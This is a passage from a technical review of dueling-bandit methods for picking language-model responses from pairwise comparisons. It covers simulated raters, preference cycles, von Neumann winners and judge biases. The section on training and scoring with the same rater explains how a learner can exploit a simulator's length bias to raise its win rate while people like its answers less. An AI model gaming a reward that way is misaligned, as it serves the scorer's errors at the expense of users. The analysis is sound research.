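Mao and colleagues compared ID-TAP with double TS, using the same personas and the same ten duels per request. The tasks included writing headlines, abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts. A language model that could see the user's actual text played the user. It also judged the final response against one written without a persona. ID-TAP's average win rate was 83.6%, compared with 79.3% for double TS and 78.9% for a neural method based on upper confidence bounds. ID-TAP beat double TS on all seven data sets, by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points.

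The original double TS is poorly suited to this task because 400 personas form 79,800 pairs, and after ten duels almost all of the pairs still have no recorded results. ID-TAP's network can apply the result of one duel to similar personas and requests, so some of its lead may come from how it learns rather than how it chooses pairs.

Another test by Mao and colleagues supports this explanation. They varied how ID-TAP chose its duels and measured how closely the final responses matched the user's own text, on a normalised scale where higher is better:

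| Choice of duels | Product reviews | Reddit posts | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random personas | 0.615 | 0.516 | 0.507 |
| Champion and random challenger | 0.778 | 0.644 | 0.618 |
| Champion and information-directed challenger | 0.783 | 0.664 | 0.629 |

Including the champion made a large difference, while choosing the challenger carefully added at most 0.02.

The simulated user in this second test used each response's overlap with the real text, a number between 0 and 1, directly as the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula. A response with 0.1 more overlap than its opponent would then win only 52.5% of their duels, so ten duels would provide very little information. The improvements seem too large for such noisy feedback, unless the experiment scaled the overlap in a way that the formula omits.

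Regret matters again when a real user judges the duels. With ten duels, the user reads up to twenty drafts before getting the final response, which might be acceptable for headlines but not for abstracts. Averaged over five of the tasks, ID-TAP overtook the other methods after about four duels per request. Putting the champion in every pair also gives the user at least one draft that the system predicts will be good.

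## Whether people's comparisons fit the assumptions

The experiments with language models used reward models and language-model judges, rather than people, to decide nearly all the duels. The simulated raters of 2024 and 2026 follow the Bradley–Terry model by construction. Every answer comes from a single reward function, so preferences can't form cycles. Each answer is an independent draw, and the order of the two responses doesn't affect it. A learner that assumes the Bradley–Terry model is therefore tested on raters that fit it, but people may differ from those raters in each of these ways.

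### How closely one simulator matches people

The simulator that Dwaracherla and colleagues built agreed with 75.5% of new human choices about helpfulness and 74.8% about harmlessness. Whether this is good depends on how much people disagree with each other. Two of the simulator's answers to the same duel agreed 62% of the time on average (with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points between duels), about what a 75–25 split would produce. If people are also split 75–25, even a perfect predictor could match only about 75% of single human choices, and the simulator is already near the limit. If people agree more often than that, many of the mismatches are the simulator's mistakes. With only one human choice per duel, the test can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

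People may well agree more often than the simulator does. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on building preference data, reports 81% agreement for human annotation on objective questions and 76% on subjective ones. It used different pairs and probably measured agreement differently, so this is only weak evidence that the simulator is noisier than people.

The 75% figure also applies to pairs from Anthropic's data, while the experiment used the simulator to compare responses selected from pools of 100. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that a reward model made more mistakes on pairs where it was more uncertain, and that it was more uncertain on data unlike its training set. Rules that favor unusual responses may therefore give a simulator the pairs it judges least accurately.

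Asghari and colleagues built their simulator on a much larger language model than the learner's, so that the simulator's choices would be too complex for the learner to copy easily. They expect this to make the results more likely to carry over to people. Using a larger model does make the learning problem harder, but the simulator's choices may still differ from those people would make.

### Training and scoring with the same rater

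When the same simulator answers the duels and computes the win rate, learning the simulator's errors raises a learner's win rate. Suppose people care only about accuracy, but the simulator adds 0.5 to the reward for every extra paragraph. A long response has accuracy worth 1.0 and four extra paragraphs, while a short one has accuracy worth 2.0 and no extra paragraphs. The simulator gives them rewards of 3.0 and 2.0 and picks the long one 73% of the time, while people pick the short one 73% of the time. A learner that discovers the simulator's bias toward length sooner gets a higher win rate but returns responses that people like less.

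The design still measures how fast each rule learns an unfamiliar reward function. The ranking of the rules could hold for people even if the win rates don't, as long as the simulator's mistakes don't favour one rule. A second simulator, fitted to other people's choices and used only for scoring, would provide a partial check with little extra work.

### One reward scale for everyone

Dwaracherla and colleagues describe the learner as optimising for a pool of raters rather than for any one person. They believe, but did not measure, that most of the disagreement in their simulator comes from differences between raters. If so, some of what the learner treats as noise is information about who is answering. Suppose 60% of users always prefer a short answer and 40% always prefer a long one. The learner estimates a reward gap of 0.41 and gives everyone the short answer. After a million duels, its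 particles all agree and its measured regret is zero, but 40% of users still get the answer they like less. More duels can't fix this unless the context includes something about the user.

### Preferences that form a cycle

Differences between raters can also leave a pool without a best response. Suppose three equally large groups rank three responses like this:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
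|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each response therefore beats one rival 67% of the time and loses to the other 67% of the time. The population's preferences form a cycle even though each individual's are consistent. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) point out this possibility in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*.

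No reward function can represent such a cycle. If each pair is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three responses the same reward and predicts a 50% chance of winning in every duel. With enough data, the particles converge on this prediction, so the learner's estimated uncertainty about these duels disappears. Best-of-N then returns whichever response scores slightly higher by chance, although two-thirds of raters would prefer another response in the pool.

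### The von Neumann winner

Dudík and colleagues propose a goal that exists even when preferences are cyclic. A von Neumann winner is a set of probabilities $w(a)$ for choosing among the responses, such that the chosen response wins at least half the time on average against any rival $b$:

$$\sum_a w(a)\,P(a \succ b) \ge \tfrac12 \quad \text{for every } b,$$

where a response has a 50% chance against itself. In the example, the winner chooses A, B and C with probability one-third each. Against A, it ties when it draws A, wins 33% of the time when it draws B and 67% when it draws C, which averages to 50%.

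The probabilities are usually unequal. If A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 80%, the von Neumann winner chooses A with probability 1/3, B with 1/2 and C with 1/6. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equally many duels for each pair would rank B and C equal and A last, so best-of-N would never return A. If best-of-N broke the tie by always returning C, a system that always answered with B would beat it 70% of the time.

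Such a mixture always exists, which can be shown with a game in which two players each secretly choose a response and a rater picks the winner. John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that each player has a best mixed strategy. Since both players have the same options, the most either can guarantee is winning half the time, and the best mixture achieves this. If one response beats all the others, it is the von Neumann winner and no randomness is needed.

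The original double TS instead searches for a Copeland winner, the option that beats the most others. Dudík and colleagues show that duplicates can change the Copeland winner. Adding an exact copy of A to the pool in the table makes C the only Copeland winner, because C then beats two responses and the others beat one each, even though nobody's preferences have changed. In the von Neumann winner, the two copies share A's one-third. Pools sampled from one language model often contain near-copies, so this weakness could matter in practice.

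Learning a mixture takes many duels. With $K$ options, the algorithms that Dudík and colleagues designed for randomly chosen pairs need on the order of $K^2/\varepsilon^2$ duels, times a logarithmic factor, to learn a mixture that wins with probability at least $1/2 - \varepsilon/2$ against any rule in a given class. For 16 options and a win probability of at least 45%, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $K^2/\varepsilon^2$ is 25,600.

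Liu and colleagues formally define the goal of their SEA system as finding the von Neumann winner. But they assume that every prompt has a best response and that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Under these assumptions, the goal reduces to finding the response with the highest reward.

### How common cycles are

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved that a reward model can represent majority preferences if and only if they contain no cycles. They also proved that when at least three raters rank the responses at random, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 100% very quickly as the number of responses grows. In the simplest case, where every ranking is equally likely, three raters ranking three responses produce a cycle 5.6% of the time (in 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings).

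A cycle among poor responses does no harm if some other response beats them all. Liu, Long and colleagues show that such an overall winner also becomes less likely as responses are added. If three raters rank $n$ responses and all rankings are equally likely, the probability of a winner falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so quadrupling the number of responses roughly halves it. Under that assumption, however, the population as a whole has no preference between responses, and any cycle depends on which three people happened to answer. Most people agree that a wrong or garbled response is worse than a good one, so cycles are probably much rarer in practice.

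There is less direct evidence about people. *Skywork-Reward-V2* calls human preferences "often intransitive", citing earlier work. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) hypothesizes that people agree on general qualities such as truthfulness, while trade-offs involving style or brevity create loops in their preferences. Dudík and colleagues found that the chance of an overall winner dropped rapidly as they added search-ranking formulas to the pool, but their users were also simulated.

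*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language-model judges were inconsistent when comparing three models' responses to the same instruction. The judges saw each pair in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo was inconsistent on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, most often when the three models were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo was inconsistent on 21% to 23%, only slightly below the 25% rate at which a judge flipping a coin for each pair would produce a cycle. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found a rate of 10.8% for a small Llama 3 model.

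*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also found fewer cycles with a stronger judge, GPT-4o, than with a small Llama model. Having the judge reason before giving its verdict made pairwise rankings more accurate but also produced more cycles. All of these judges are now old, and current ones are probably more consistent.

One explanation for cycles in a model's preferences is that the model behaves like a group of raters. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that a model switches between several rankings, each consistent by itself, and that cycles appear when researchers combine answers that follow different rankings.

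Cycles on single prompts can disappear in averages. Xu, Ruis and colleagues compared 20 models using GPT-4-Turbo and found no cycle in the average win rates. The ranking from a full tournament had a 96.4% correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking from human votes. Judges can therefore rank models well even if they are unreliable on a particular pair. A learner choosing a response to one prompt doesn't benefit from this averaging, and double TS tends to compare responses of similar quality, where GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent.

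### Independent answers

Busa-Fekete and colleagues state the usual assumption that each duel's outcome is independent of earlier outcomes and that its probability stays the same over time. Independence fails whenever one person answers many duels. Someone who gets the same question twice will probably give the same answer, so the second answer adds almost no information.

Suppose again that 60% of people prefer short answers, and that a company collects 1,000 comparisons of short and long answers. If 1,000 people make one comparison each, short answers will almost certainly win the majority. If ten people make 100 each, there is a 17% chance that most of the ten prefer long answers. The learner would treat both datasets as 1,000 independent observations and assign them the same confidence. In the second case, a rule that chooses duels by uncertainty would therefore stop comparing short and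 long answers too soon.

Preferences may also change over time. Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake (2026), in *CUPID in the Model Zoo*, allow a user's priorities, such as cost or length, to change between interactions. Old duels would then reflect preferences the user no longer has.

### Order, length and style

GPT-4o tends to favour the response shown first, according to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. If being first adds 0.5 to a response's reward, the first response wins 62% of duels against an equally good rival. Randomising the order brings each response's average win rate back to 50%. It also barely changes the average win rate when one response is better. With a true reward gap of 1.0, the better response wins 82% of duels when shown first and 62% when shown second, which averages 72%, compared with 73% without the position bias.

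The bias is worse if the system displays responses in the order the learner picked them. Thompson sampling with the most uncertain rival picks a likely winner first, so that response would get the bonus for being shown first in every duel, and the learner would become too confident in its favourites. The problem is milder in Double TS. If two-thirds of the particles rank A above B, A would be shown first in two-thirds of their duels and would win 54% of those duels overall, even if both responses were equally good.

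Judgments are more reliable when a judge sees each pair of responses in both orders, but Xu, Ruis and colleagues still found cycles after averaging over the two orders. *Who can we trust?* (2026) therefore uses several judges and estimates how reliable each one is.

Changing the order of the responses can't remove an effect of length or style, because these are properties of the responses. RM-Bench is a benchmark that tests whether a judge can ignore style and notice small differences in content. Xu, Lu and colleagues report that a leading reward model was right only 46.6% of the time on the hard part of RM-Bench, which is worse than guessing. DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons before judging, was right 78.9% of the time. A reward model used as a simulated rater may share this weakness, and a learner trained on its answers would learn to write in the favoured style.

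These measurements are of models, but people may have similar biases. A person who prefers longer answers may also find them more useful, in which case the reward model should include length.

### Duels answered by people

Nguyen and colleagues ran an experiment in which people judged duels chosen by a bandit rule. The options were whole language models or image generators, and each participant was looking for one that suited them. The system, CUPID, scores each model by its estimated value plus a bonus for uncertainty, minus a penalty for cost, and shows responses from the two highest-scoring models. The user picks one response and can add a comment such as "I need a cheap model".

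Fifty-one volunteers used CUPID alongside a system modelled on Chatbot Arena, without knowing which was which. They wrote their own prompts, chose between two responses from each system, and then rated the model that each system recommended:

| Rating | CUPID higher | Equal | CUPID lower | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 43% | 24% | 33% | 0.496 |
| Keeping to the budget | 59% | 29% | 12% | below 0.001 |

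CUPID was better at saving money, but the two systems didn't clearly differ in quality. Participants saw what each system had spent before they rated it, so the budget result partly reflects the displayed costs. In the 15 sessions where people wrote text prompts with no set objectives, CUPID's model got the higher quality rating in 67% and the lower one in 13%, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.058). The rival system also chose its pairs adaptively, so the experiment doesn't show whether either system is better than random pairing.

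Chatbot Arena is a large deployed example. According to Nguyen and colleagues, it shows models more often if their scores are high or uncertain. It uses people's votes to rank models, not to find the best response to a prompt. ChatGPT is closer to double TS, since it sometimes asks users to choose between two responses. Liu and colleagues write that it does so "strategically" while keeping both responses good, but they give only an example, with no selection rule or results.

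No published study seems to have tested double TS on live human choices. The experiments that applied it to language models used simulated raters or judge models, and Wu and Liu's experiments used simulated duels.

A first test with people could be fairly small. Double TS showed its tenfold saving within about 3,000 duels in the 2024 simulation, so researchers could have people judge that many for each rule. A different group could then make 1,600 direct choices between the two trained systems' responses. If their answers were independent, the standard error would be 1.25 percentage points, small enough to detect a 55–45 preference clearly.
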